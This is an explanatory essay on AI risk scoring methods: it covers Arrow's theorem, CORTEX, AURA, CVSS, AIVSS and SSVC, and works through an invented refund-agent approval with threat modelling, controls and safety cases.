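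Another objection is that the rule shouldn't have to work for every combination of rankings. Michael Morreau argues that the rankings of scientific theories on each criterion don't vary enough to justify this requirement. A theory's simplicity is fixed, unlike a voter's opinion of a candidate. The objection has some force for AI too, because tools that resist attack well may often rank well for safety, which would make cycles rarer. But Arrow included the condition because people choose the rule before they know the preferences. A committee that writes a scoring formula before anyone tests the tools is in a similar position.

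The most important limit is that Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and it assumes that no one can compare the size of a gain on one criterion with the size of a loss on another. Okasha avoided the paradox by using richer information. In his example, scientists multiply a theory's initial probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. They can combine the two criteria this way because probabilities are real quantities. The letting agency's expected loss, which multiplies a frequency by a cost in pounds, works for the same reason.

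Jacob Stegenga replies that scientists mostly have only rankings of how well a theory does on each virtue, with no common measure across virtues. Many AI assessments have the same limitation. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich propose grading every criterion on a shared set of grades, each with the same meaning for every criterion. A hospital could do this, but someone would have to decide that "poor" resistance to attack is exactly as bad as "poor" safety.

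The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a composite score for AI. If assessors have only rankings, every rule for combining them will break at least one of the five conditions, and turning the rankings into numbers doesn't help unless the numbers measure something. The theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives, so it doesn't cover a plain choice between deploying and refusing, but it does cover the hospital's decision once the hospital also considers waiting or restricting the tool.

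### Building a score from real trade-offs

Supporters of scoring can accept all of this and reply that it rules out only careless scores. *Multi-attribute utility theory* is the standard formal method for building a better one. Analysts convert each measurement into its value to the decision-maker, since cutting a heart attack patient's wait from 20 minutes to 10 may be worth more than cutting it from 70 to 60. They then ask about trade-offs in real units, such as how many more misranked patients a year the hospital would accept if the average wait fell by five minutes. The answers determine the weights, and the formula can also account for criteria that affect each other.

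The Government Analysis Function recommends a similar process, in which experts judge how well each option performs, using objective evidence as far as possible, and the people responsible for the decision supply the preferences. One person may do both jobs, but keeping them separate makes it harder for someone who wants tool A to give it too high a resistance score.

This answers most of the mathematical objections, but it takes a lot of work, and the result reflects the preferences of whoever answered the questions. According to the guide, the method shows what decision-makers should do to be consistent with preferences they have already stated, and it rarely captures everything relevant. For decisions about public spending, UK government officials may use the method to assess a long list of options, but must compare the shortlist by costs and benefits or by cost-effectiveness.

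Disagreement about the weights doesn't always affect the result. Analysts can check whether it does by varying the weights, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the comparison of the two triage tools, A wins whenever resistance has less than 20 per cent of the weight, and B wins whenever it has more than about 43 per cent. Between those figures, the winner depends on how the hospital divides the rest. If every manager wants resistance to have between 45 and 60 per cent, they can choose B without agreeing on an exact figure. But varying the weights can't reveal a criterion that everyone forgot or evidence that the formula counts twice.

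### Rules that limit compensation

A scorer can also prevent a strength from offsetting a dangerous weakness. IEC 31010 lets analysts eliminate any option that fails a necessary criterion, and the civil service guide describes setting a minimum for each criterion before scoring starts. With a minimum of 4 for resistance, the hospital would reject tool A without calculating its average. The guide warns against setting stricter limits than necessary, because they may exclude a good option.

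A minimum score prevents other scores from making up for a weakness only if the weak score falls below the minimum. A tool that scored 4 for resistance would pass, and its other scores could then fully make up for that weakness. Judging each tool by its lowest score avoids this but ignores its other scores, so a tool with scores of 5, 5 and 5 would beat one with 4, 10 and 10. This rule also compares scores on different criteria directly, so it works only if a given score means the same thing on every scale.

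*Outranking methods* compare options criterion by criterion, and are designed for cases where a strong result on one criterion may not make up for a weak result on another. According to the guide, they produce only an order of preference. The hospital could learn that B is better than A, but not whether B is better by enough to justify a higher price.

### Ranking three hundred systems

A health authority with 300 AI systems and enough staff to audit 20 a year can't hold a workshop on trade-offs for each one, so it has to decide which to look at first. The 2009 edition of IEC 31010 says people often use risk indices, like risk matrices, for this kind of screening.

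A rough total is easier to defend here because mistakes do less harm. Ranking a dangerous system 40th delays its audit, but if the authority used the same score to approve systems, the same mistake could put a dangerous one into use. The authority can also reduce the harm from compensation by auditing any system with one very low rating first, whatever its total.

A ranking still doesn't show whether any of the systems are acceptable, because one of the 300 would come first whether all of them were too dangerous or all were fine.

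### Which disagreements could more evidence settle?

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. An average of ordinal ratings depends on the numbers assigned to them, and no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Negotiation can't solve either problem, but measuring real quantities can avoid both. Double counting and ignored interactions are modelling mistakes, which people can correct once they know how the parts of a system affect each other.

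The remaining disagreement is about values. Suppose two doctors agree that a triage tool would cut the average wait by five minutes and misrank one more seriously ill patient a year, but disagree about whether to use it. Another test of the tool wouldn't settle the argument, because they already accept the same facts. The 2009 edition of the international standard says that most problems with several criteria have no conclusive or unique solution.

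Taking the weights from past data doesn't remove the choice either. Krisper describes a score that Austria's employment service introduced in 2018 to predict unemployed people's chances of finding work. Its designers inferred the weights from historical records, and the formula gave women lower chances than men. The records could help show how employers had treated women, but they couldn't settle whether a public service should use that pattern to rate them.

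People who disagree about weights may partly be disagreeing about facts. A hospital's security manager might want to give resistance half the weight because she expects patients to try to trick the tool every day, while the finance director wants to give it a tenth because he expects one attempt a year. Neither reason addresses how much harm an attempt would do. If they put the number of attempts into the harm estimate, where evidence can correct it, they may find that they agree about the weights, or that they disagree about something evidence can't settle.

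## How do existing single scores for AI systems work?

Several groups have built composite scores for AI despite these difficulties, because organisations need some way to compare their systems, and a health authority might have 300 of them. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) treats the lack of an established composite score as a gap to fill. It objects that the EU AI Act only sorts uses into broad categories, that NIST's framework includes no scoring method, and that impact assessments tend to produce commentary. It argues that without numbers, engineers can't tell whether a chatbot's false answers are more dangerous than a recommendation system that is slowly losing accuracy.

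### CORTEX

CORTEX produces a separate score, rather than one for the whole system, for each of 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection, leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes.

An assessor starts with likelihood and impact, each rated from 0 to 5. The likelihood depends on how often that kind of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, compared with the other kinds. The impact depends on the type of harm. Leaked personal data and physical injury get a 5, for example, and false answers get a 3. The assessor divides both ratings by 5 and puts them into a formula that gives a severity, U, between 0 and 1:

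U = 1 − e^(−k × likelihood × impact)

The constant *k* controls how steeply the curve rises, and the published scores use *k* = 3. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U = 1 − e^(−3 × 1 × 0.8) = 0.909.

The final score is a weighted sum of U and five modifiers. In the table below, the chatbot column reproduces the published score for prompt injection. The last column uses the paper's default modifiers for a medical diagnostic assistant, the closest match to the hospital's triage tool.

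| Part of the score | Weight | Chatbot | Diagnostic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| U: severity | 0.35 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| C: sensitivity of the context | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| G: governance | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| T: technical exposure | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E: reach of the deployment | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| R: residual risk | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Score** | | **0.756** | **0.881** |

A score of at least 0.85 is "critical" and calls for immediate mitigation. The other levels are high (from 0.70), moderate (from 0.50), low (from 0.30) and minimal. Prompt injection is therefore a high risk in the chatbot and a critical one in the medical tool, which seems reasonable.

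Other results are harder to defend. The chatbot's modifiers add 0.4375 to the score of every failure, and U can add at most 0.333. Every vulnerability in the chatbot therefore scores between 0.438 and 0.770, so none can be rated minimal or critical, however rare or disastrous it is. In the diagnostic assistant, a failure with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.56, which is moderate.

Muhammad and colleagues say the curve makes the most dangerous combinations stand out, but it flattens at the top. U rises by 0.25 when likelihood times impact, on the original scales, goes from 5 to 10, but by only 0.04 when it goes from 20 to the maximum of 25. The modifiers don't help set priorities within one system either. They are the same for all 29 groups in the published scorecard, so the ranking is the same as if likelihood were simply multiplied by impact.

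The governance modifier can also wrongly raise the risk score when governance improves. Muhammad and colleagues intend it to reflect how much oversight a use requires, so a high-risk use gets a higher value. But they also give higher values to organisations with better-audited AI management. If a hospital's modifier rose from 0.80 to 0.95 because it passed an outside audit, the risk score of every vulnerability in its triage tool would rise by about 0.02.

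Their account of residual risk is also inconsistent. They define R as the risk left after safeguards, but report that lowering it from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one vulnerability's score by 0.02 to 0.03. Under their formula, the score would fall by 0.0075.

The last layer of CORTEX is a Monte Carlo simulation. For ten of the vulnerability groups, the researchers varied likelihood and impact by up to 10 per cent, varied the modifiers slightly and recalculated the score 1,000 times. For prompt injection, the median was 0.755, and 90 per cent of the results were at or below 0.771. The range is narrow because the researchers chose narrow ranges for the inputs. The simulation can't show whether the original ratings were wrong, for example if a likelihood rated 5 should have been a 2.

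It also compares CORTEX scores only with other CORTEX scores. Muhammad and colleagues didn't check whether systems with higher scores went on to cause more harm. The real-world evidence comes from the incident counts. The researchers say they sorted more than 1,200 incidents into the 29 groups by hand, but the counts in their table add up to 624. They don't report whether a second person would have sorted the incidents the same way. They acknowledge that incidents are underreported in the databases and that the impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement.

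The counts can badly mislead a particular user. One of the 29 groups covers cases where people trust a system too much because of how its screen presents the results. This group has only two recorded incidents, so its likelihood score is 0 and it ties for last place. But it could be one of the most serious dangers for a triage tool that shows nurses its ranking as a tidy numbered list.

### AURA

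*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores only a single action that an AI agent is about to take. A language model reads the action and its context, proposes relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, and rates each one from 0 to 1. A person can review the ratings. The action's *gamma* score is the weighted average of the ratings, multiplied by 100.

Under the sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if gamma is below 30. From 30 to 60 it must apply safeguards, and above 60 it refers the action to a person. In the paper's example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to create an account on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, mainly because of concerns about consent and autonomy, so the agent stops to confirm the email address and verify the user.

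Gamma is an average, so low risk ratings on most dimensions can offset a very high one. Suppose the letting agency's agent is about to email a tenant's new address to a stranger. The model rates the privacy risk at 1.0 and four other dimensions at 0.1 each. With equal weights, gamma is 100 × (1.0 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 28, which is low enough that the email would be approved under the sample thresholds.

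Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipated this problem. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the email would score 72. When the average is low but the spread is high, they advise reviewing the outliers. A developer can also add a rule that sends any action with a high privacy rating to a person, whatever its average score.

The software saves time by storing its scores and reusing them when the agent repeats an action. It also adapts to its user. If someone regularly approves sign-ups after a notification, later low-risk sign-ups can go ahead without one. This is convenient for an attentive user, but a clerk who rushes through 300 draft approvals in a morning would also cause the software to stop notifying her.

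The evidence for AURA is working software and the sign-up example, which shows how the process runs but not that 58 was the right score. The paper gives no figures on how often the scores matched expert judgement, whether reviewers agreed with each other or whether the agent did less damage as a result. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite research in which language models gave different answers to equivalent questions, and they conclude that models alone can't evaluate risk reliably in most contexts. Their solution is human review, so the quality of the score depends on a reviewer whose accuracy they didn't measure.

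### The security score behind them

Muhammad and colleagues modelled part of CORTEX on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. An assessor records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or a victim's help, and how it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The answers produce a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

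Suppose the letting agency's mail server has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily read all its messages without a password, but not change them. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the flaw has a base score of 7.5. If the attacker first had to trick an employee into clicking a link, the score would be 6.5. A bank with the same server would get the same scores, even though it would lose more in an attack.

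FIRST therefore warns users that a CVSS base score measures severity, not risk, and that they should not use it alone to assess risk. CVSS 4.0 has optional metrics for known attacks and for an organisation's own circumstances, but someone has to fill them in. FIRST's warning weakens part of the argument for an AI equivalent, because Muhammad and colleagues present CVSS as one of the ways cybersecurity routinely quantifies risk.

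### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is adapting CVSS for AI agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Ken Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version to 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 severity score and adds ten "amplification factors" for features of an agent that can make a flaw more dangerous. An online guide, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, states that these features include the agent's independence and its range of tools, and that final scores run from 0 to 10. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations.

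The idea behind the amplification factors is sound, because the same weakness in the letting agency's model becomes much more serious once the model can send emails by itself.

OWASP describes the score as a data point that can inform a decision to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. The documentation includes a caveat about doing arithmetic with ordinal scales. OWASP also says that its ten core risks for agents often overlap and reinforce each other, so adding the ten scores to rate a whole agent would count some dangers more than once.

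The ten risks are listed in order of severity as judged by experts, with tool misuse first, and an appendix ranks them using a survey of contributors. Expert opinion is a reasonable starting point for such a new kind of system, but a survey of the project's own contributors isn't an independent check, and it can't show whether agents with higher scores suffer more attacks.

Spektion, a security vendor that promotes a different approach, says AIVSS is hard to adopt and its scores are hard to keep current because AI tools change so often. It also says AIVSS needs to start from a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. If so, the score would miss much of what makes the letting agency's agent dangerous. The owner chose in the settings to let the agent email strangers, and that choice would probably never get a CVE.

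### A decision tree instead of a number

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads to an action without calculating a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published it in 2019, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses its own version. In that version, a team answers four questions about a software flaw:

| Question | Possible answers |
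|---|---|
| Are attackers using it? | No evidence of it; a demonstration is public; yes |
| Could they automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much control would it give them? | Partial; total |
| How much could it affect the organisation's mission and public well-being? | Low; medium; high |

Each of the 36 combinations leads to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "track*" means watching it more closely in the meantime. "Attend" means involving managers and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

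If nobody has attacked the letting agency's mail server and the stakes are low, the flaw leads only to "track", despite its CVSS score of 7.5. A flaw leads to "act" if criminals already exploit it automatically, it gives them total control and it could close an emergency department.

People still have to answer the tree's questions, and somebody chose the action at the end of each branch. But a manager who disagrees can point to the branch she would change, which is easier than arguing about whether a weight should be 0.15 or 0.20. The effect of one answer can also depend on the others, which a weighted sum doesn't allow. "Stakeholder-specific" means that a software maker and its customers can use different trees, because they have different actions available.

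SSVC covers only the response to a known flaw. It wouldn't help the hospital with a triage model that misreads one patient in 200 when nobody is attacking it.

### Rules that give the same answer every time

Two assessors can study the same system and reach different conclusions. Huang and colleagues address this problem by having software apply the rules that rate how feasible each ATLAS attack remains.

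The rules treat some controls as mandatory and others as substitutes for each other. A defence is as strong as its weakest mandatory control or its strongest substitute, whichever is lower. Suppose the letting agency's defence against a fraudster has two mandatory controls, login checks (rated 2 out of 3) and a limit on outgoing addresses (rated 3), and two substitutes, automatic monitoring (0) and the clerk's review (1). The weakest mandatory control is rated 2 and the strongest substitute is rated 1, so the strength of the defence is 1. If there are no other defences against the attack, its feasibility is 2 out of 3.

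Huang and colleagues checked the rules with a solver, a program that searches systematically for counterexamples. They checked that every possible set of control scores produces a rating, that ratings stay on the scale, that the rules apply in the intended order, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. All 302 checks passed. A check like the one on strengthening controls would have exposed the problem with CORTEX's governance modifier.

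The checks prove that the software follows its rules, but they can't prove that the rules are right. Different decisions about which controls can replace each other give very different results for the letting agency:

| Decision about the agency's four controls | Strength of the defence | Feasibility of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two are mandatory and two are substitutes | 1 | 2 |
| All four are mandatory | 0 | 3 (highest) |
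| Any one can replace the others | 3 | 0 (lowest) |

Each decision gives the same answer every time the software runs, but at least two of the answers must be wrong. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in the five open-source projects they assessed. When they made every control mandatory, all 54 attack techniques got the highest feasibility rating in every project, and strengthening a group of controls changed nothing. Under the other two policies, the same improvements lowered the total in all five projects.

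The control scores also depend on who assigns them. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects, using the same permitted files. They gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement, allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. It was 0.41 when only identical scores counted, and 0.73 on the version that gives the most credit for near misses.

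The two assessors disagreed most over security scanning in KServe, which one rated 0 and the other 2. Such disagreements tended to arise where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anything enforced it. Huang and colleagues think one-level differences are unlikely to affect the final ratings much. However, the difference between 0 and 1 can determine whether an attack gets the highest feasibility rating, and they don't report what ratings the second assessor's scores would have produced.

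The experiment also used only 15 of the full method's 62 controls, because public code repositories could provide evidence only for those. The researchers scored a control as missing if they couldn't find it, so a project with good private procedures may look weaker than it is. They gave every attack the same impact, 2 out of 3, because they didn't know where anyone would use the software. The totals therefore can't distinguish a leak of viewing times from a leak of a tenant's new address. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with real attacks.

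It did respond to real improvements. Huang and colleagues copied two projects and added automated security scanning and a process for listing software components to each copy. In each copy, one attack technique dropped to the lowest feasibility level, and an auditor could trace the change to specific files.

### Choosing a score and testing it

None of these scores includes a system's benefits. Two triage tools with the same dangers get the same score, even if one gets heart attack patients treated ten minutes sooner and the other saves no time.

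CORTEX includes legal status as just one component of its score. Its defaults label facial recognition in public surveillance an "unacceptable risk" under the EU AI Act and give it a governance value of 1.00. An internal research model gets 0.60, and the difference adds only 0.06 to the final score. If a use is illegal, no other part of the score should be able to offset that.

The scores don't measure much of an organisation's readiness either. Huang and colleagues' method can detect a written plan for security incidents, but not whether the night staff could follow it. An agent running AURA can refer a dangerous action to a person, but the score doesn't show whether anyone is available at night to respond.

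Each method is still useful for a narrower job:

| Method | What it rates | A job it suits |
|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 29 kinds of failure in one system | Reminding a team of failures it may have overlooked |
| AURA | One action by an agent | Deciding when the agent should stop and ask |
| CVSS | One software flaw | Describing how severe the flaw is technically |
| AIVSS | A security weakness in an agent | Comparing weaknesses that the team already knows about |
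| SSVC | One software flaw in one organisation | Deciding how urgently to respond |
| Executable ATLAS rules | Attack techniques against one system | Checking whether an update has improved its defences |

A score meant to predict harm would need a different kind of test. Researchers would have to score many systems before deployment and then check them all for harm in the same way. Suppose 30 of the health authority's 300 systems have a serious hidden problem. If the authority audited 20 systems at random, it would find two of those 30 on average. If the 20 systems with the highest scores included eight of the 30, the score would help the authority choose which systems to audit.

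The researchers would also have to compare the score with a simpler method, such as asking experienced staff to name the 20 systems that worry them most. If the staff's list also included eight of the dangerous systems, the authority could skip calculating the score. The papers on CORTEX, AURA and the executable rules report no such test.

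## How can the partial tools be used together in one decision?

An organisation can reach one decision without having one score. It can answer the separate questions in order, and settle beforehand which answers would stop the launch and which would only change its terms. One workable sequence has seven steps:

| Step | Result | Possible effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | A description of the task, users, data and permissions, with a limit for each kind of harm | Narrows what the system may do |
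| 2. Check the law | A legal category and its duties | Stops a banned use |
| 3. Check minimum conditions of readiness | A short list of practices, each in place or missing | Delays the launch until all are in place |
| 4. Model the threats | A list of attack routes | Removes risky permissions |
| 5. Assess each harm | A separate estimate for each harm | Shows which limits the system would exceed |
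| 6. Add controls and reassess | New estimates, including any new risks | Sends the team back to an earlier step |
| 7. Record who accepts the remaining risk | Names, terms and the events that reopen the decision | Approves, restricts or refuses the use |

Questions that take little work to answer and could end the project come first. A lawyer can often spot a banned use in a day, while a harm estimate may take weeks, and a team that has already done that work will be reluctant to accept that it can't launch. Threat modelling comes before the harm estimates because judging how likely an attack is requires knowing the possible routes. Controls come after the estimates so that the organisation spends its money on its largest problems. Nobody can sensibly accept the residual risk until the final estimates are complete.

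Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes how an organisation can instead start by setting up an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, then use NIST's functions to manage risk, and treat the EU AI Act's duties as a legal minimum. That order suits a company that expects to run dozens of AI systems. For a single launch, it could mean months of work on a management system before anyone checks whether the use is legal.

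### A refund agent

This case and its figures are invented. A retailer wants an AI agent to handle 200,000 customer service conversations a year. The agent would look up orders, decide which customers qualify for refunds and pay those refunds. The retailer expects to save $400,000 a year in staff time.

The first design lets the agent open any record in the customer database and refund any purchase. Before anyone tests it, the directors set three limits. Wrong refunds may cost at most $60,000 a year. The yearly chance of a data leak costing $1 million or more must stay below 1 per cent. At most 100 customers a year may lose a refund that the retailer owes them.

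The retailer's lawyers find nothing that bans the agent. If the agent serves customers in the EU, they must know that they are dealing with AI, and data protection law covers their records. Many countries also give customers a legal right to a refund for faulty goods, so some wrong refusals would break the law.

The directors then set three minimum conditions of readiness. Someone on duty must be able to switch off the agent's refunds within 15 minutes at any hour, the system must log the reason for every refund and refusal, and trained staff must have the authority to overrule the agent. The retailer has the logs and the staff, but nobody is on duty at weekends. Excellent logs can't make up for that, so the directors delay the launch until there is a weekend rota.

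Software can enforce some conditions of this kind. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes automatic gates at several stages of an AI system's life, including launch, and each pass or fail leaves a record for auditors. A gate could block the launch if the logs were missing, but it couldn't check whether the person on the weekend rota would answer the phone.

The threat model lists several routes of attack. A customer could falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, or send a photo of a supposedly broken kettle with instructions to the agent hidden in the image. A stalker could learn someone's address by asking about her order. The worst route is through the agent's access to the whole database, because anyone who took control of the agent could copy thousands of records.

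The retailer also adds the agent itself to the list of attackers, a possibility that Jackson and colleagues say established cybersecurity frameworks leave out.

### Three harms and two identical scores

In tests, the agent pays a wrong refund in 0.5 per cent of conversations, and the average wrong refund is $80. At that rate, it would pay 1,000 wrong refunds a year, costing $80,000.

For the data leak, the security team uses Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature earlier attempt to put numbers on cyber risk. It separates how often attackers try, how vulnerable the system is and how much a successful attack would cost. The team estimates ten serious attempts a year, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success, so the yearly chance of a leak is about 2 per cent. A leak would cost $5 million, so the expected cost is $100,000 a year.

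The tests also suggest that the agent would wrongly refuse 600 customers a year.

The retailer has a five-by-five risk matrix. On its likelihood scale, 5 means almost certain within a year and 2 means a 1 to 10 per cent chance. On its impact scale, 2 means $10,000 to $100,000 in a year and 5 means more than $1 million.

| Harm | Expected cost to the retailer | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $80,000 a year | 5 × 2 = 10 |
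| Data leak | $100,000 a year | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Wrong refusals | None, since the retailer keeps the money | No sensible score |

The wrong refunds and the leak get the same score and have similar expected costs, but they would affect the retailer very differently. If the mistakes are independent, the retailer will pay between about 940 and 1,060 wrong refunds in most years, so it can budget for them. The leak would cost nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $5 million in each of the other two. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent, and a small retailer might not survive one.

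The two harms also need different controls. Limiting refund size wouldn't protect the database, and restricting database access wouldn't stop the agent from accepting a false story about a parcel.

The equal scores also depend on where the retailer drew its boundaries. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, any likelihood under 5 per cent scores 1, so the leak would score 1 × 5 = 5. The wrong refunds would score 5 × 3 = 15, because $80,000 falls in a higher impact band, with or without conversion to pounds. The refunds would then score three times as high as the leak, despite their lower expected cost.

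Wrong refusals are harder to place on either scale. If each wrongly refused customer was due $80, together they lose $48,000 a year, which the retailer keeps. Adding up all three harms in the retailer's accounts gives $80,000 + $100,000 − $48,000 = $132,000, and this total would look better if the agent wrongly refused more customers.

Counting the customers' losses instead would correct the direction, but $48,000 would still describe the harm poorly, because losing $80 is a small annoyance for one customer and a week's food for another. The refusals may also be unevenly spread. If people writing in a second language account for a tenth of conversations but receive 240 of the 600 wrong refusals, they are six times as likely as everyone else to be wrongly refused. The directors therefore keep a separate limit on the number of customers wrongly refused.

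### Controls and a second assessment

All three estimates exceed the directors' limits, so the retailer has to add controls or give up the deployment. In their review of risk management, Ziosi and colleagues describe safety engineering's order of preference, which is to make the design itself safe first, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Safe design comes first because protection built into a product is likely to keep working.

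For the leak, a safer design lets the agent open only the orders of the logged-in customer. The database enforces this, so a customer can't get around it by persuading the agent. The security team estimates that each attempt's chance of success falls from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent, which brings the yearly chance of a leak down to about 0.5 per cent. The retailer also adds a filter that searches replies for other people's addresses (a guard) and a notice asking customers not to share private details (a warning), but its estimate doesn't rely on either.

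Staff break down the $80,000 yearly cost of wrong refunds. Of the 1,000 mistakes, 900 average $50 each and the other 100 average $350. The retailer therefore sends any refund above $100 to a clerk. If clerks catch 80 of the 100 large mistakes, the yearly cost falls to $45,000 + $7,000 = $52,000.

For wrong refusals, the cheapest control is a button that lets customers appeal to a person. But if only 40 per cent of wrongly refused customers press it, and clerks correct 90 per cent of those cases, 384 customers still lose their money. The retailer instead has a clerk check every refusal before it becomes final, which reduces that number to 60.

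| Harm | Before controls | After controls | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $80,000 a year | $52,000 a year | $60,000 |
| Data leak | 2% chance a year | 0.5% chance a year | Below 1% |
| Wrong refusals | 600 customers a year | 60 customers a year | 100 |

Wrong refunds still score 10 on the retailer's matrix because $52,000 is in the same impact band as $80,000. A manager who looked only at the score would conclude that the clerks had made no difference.

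The team then has to assess the new design, because the controls have changed the threats. A fraudster who learns about the $100 limit can ask for five refunds of $99, so the retailer applies the limit to each customer's total for the month. It also has the payment system suspend all refunds by the agent if a day's total reaches twice the usual amount, in case a trick that works spreads online.

The controls also change what the retailer needs in order to be ready. The agent will send clerks about 4,000 large refunds and 6,000 refusals a year, or 27 cases a day. If a quarter of them arrive in January, when people return Christmas presents, clerks will get 81 a day. At five minutes each, the work grows from just over two hours a day to nearly seven. A clerk who has only two hours for it will start to approve whatever the agent suggests, and the estimate of 60 wrong refusals will no longer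 hold. The retailer has to arrange extra staff for January before it can claim the benefit of the control.

### A conditional approval

The estimates are now within the limits, but some are only guesses. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin for weak tests, changes in the system and safeguards that fail. The same reasoning applies to the retailer, although the code doesn't. If attackers tried 30 times a year instead of ten, the chance of a leak would be 1.5 per cent, over the limit.

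The retailer therefore starts by giving the agent a tenth of its conversations for three months, about 5,000 in total. Staff check every refund and refusal. They expect to find about 23 wrong refunds, along with 15 wrong refusals for the clerks to correct. If the agent were making twice as many mistakes as expected, the trial would probably show it.

The three-month trial can't check the leak estimate, because even if the true risk were 5 per cent a year, ten times the estimate, the trial would almost certainly pass without a leak. So the retailer hires outside testers to try to reach other customers' records, and won't begin the trial until they have failed.

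The approval fits on one page:

| Part of the record | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Refunds for logged-in customers, in a tenth of conversations, for three months |
| Owner of the refund losses | Head of customer service |
| Owner of the leak risk | Chief executive, because a leak could close the company |
| Owner of the wrong refusals | Head of compliance, whose budget doesn't gain from them |
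| Conditions | The $100 monthly limit, access to the logged-in customer's orders only, a clerk's check on every refusal, and a full weekend rota |
| Events that stop the agent at once | A customer sees someone else's order, or refunds reach twice the usual daily total |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, a new permission, more than 35 wrong refunds in the trial, or a backlog of more than one day |
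| End date | The agent loses its refund permission after three months unless all three owners sign again |

The retailer also has to weigh the benefits at this step. At full scale, the clerks' checks would cost $30,000 a year at $3 each, and wrong refunds and leaks would cost an expected $77,000. That leaves $293,000 of the expected saving. A saving of only $90,000 would not have covered these costs, so the retailer would have had no reason to expose its customers to the agent, even though every estimate would still have been within its limit.

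### Safety cases

The approval page records what the retailer decided, but a sceptical director may ask for reasons to believe the estimates behind it. One way to provide them is a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

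Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports it. The retailer's overall claim could be that the risks of the refund agent are under control during the trial, which depends on four smaller claims:

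| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the database through the agent | The database opens only the logged-in customer's orders | Access settings and the outside testers' report |
| Wrong refunds stay below $60,000 a year | Clerks see the large ones, and the payment system limits the rest | Test results, then the trial |
| Customers get the refunds due to them | A person checks every refusal | A second check on a sample of refusals, and the January staffing plan |
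| Staff can stop the agent quickly | Someone with authority is always on duty | The time a Saturday night drill took |

This combines a test result, a software setting and a drill without converting them into points. If the Saturday drill fails, the overall claim fails too, however good the test results are. People most often leave out the argument column. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim that the system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was enough.

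Sometimes there is no correct answer to test against. Lee and colleagues studied a trial in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score companies' bids for government contracts. No bid has a true score, so the researchers asked whether a human and the AI were at least as consistent with each other as two humans. On 200 made-up bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0 per cent between two human reviewers and 2.8 per cent between a human and the AI.

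That result is weaker than it looks, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Consistency is therefore only part of the paper's claim that the process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable". The paper also allows a generous difference of 5 percentage points between the two processes, so inconsistency could rise from 3 to 8 per cent and still count as no worse. The retailer could make a similar comparison with its own clerks, but it would first have to find out how many customers they wrongly refuse.

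Lee and colleagues also offer a pattern for updates. After each change, the owner has to show that the new version went through a proper approval process, performs no worse than the old one on safety tests and stays within set limits in use. The retailer needs this because its vendor can change the model without asking.

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing 14 people. Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the findings of his official inquiry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft's manufacturers had spent four years on the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during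 a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

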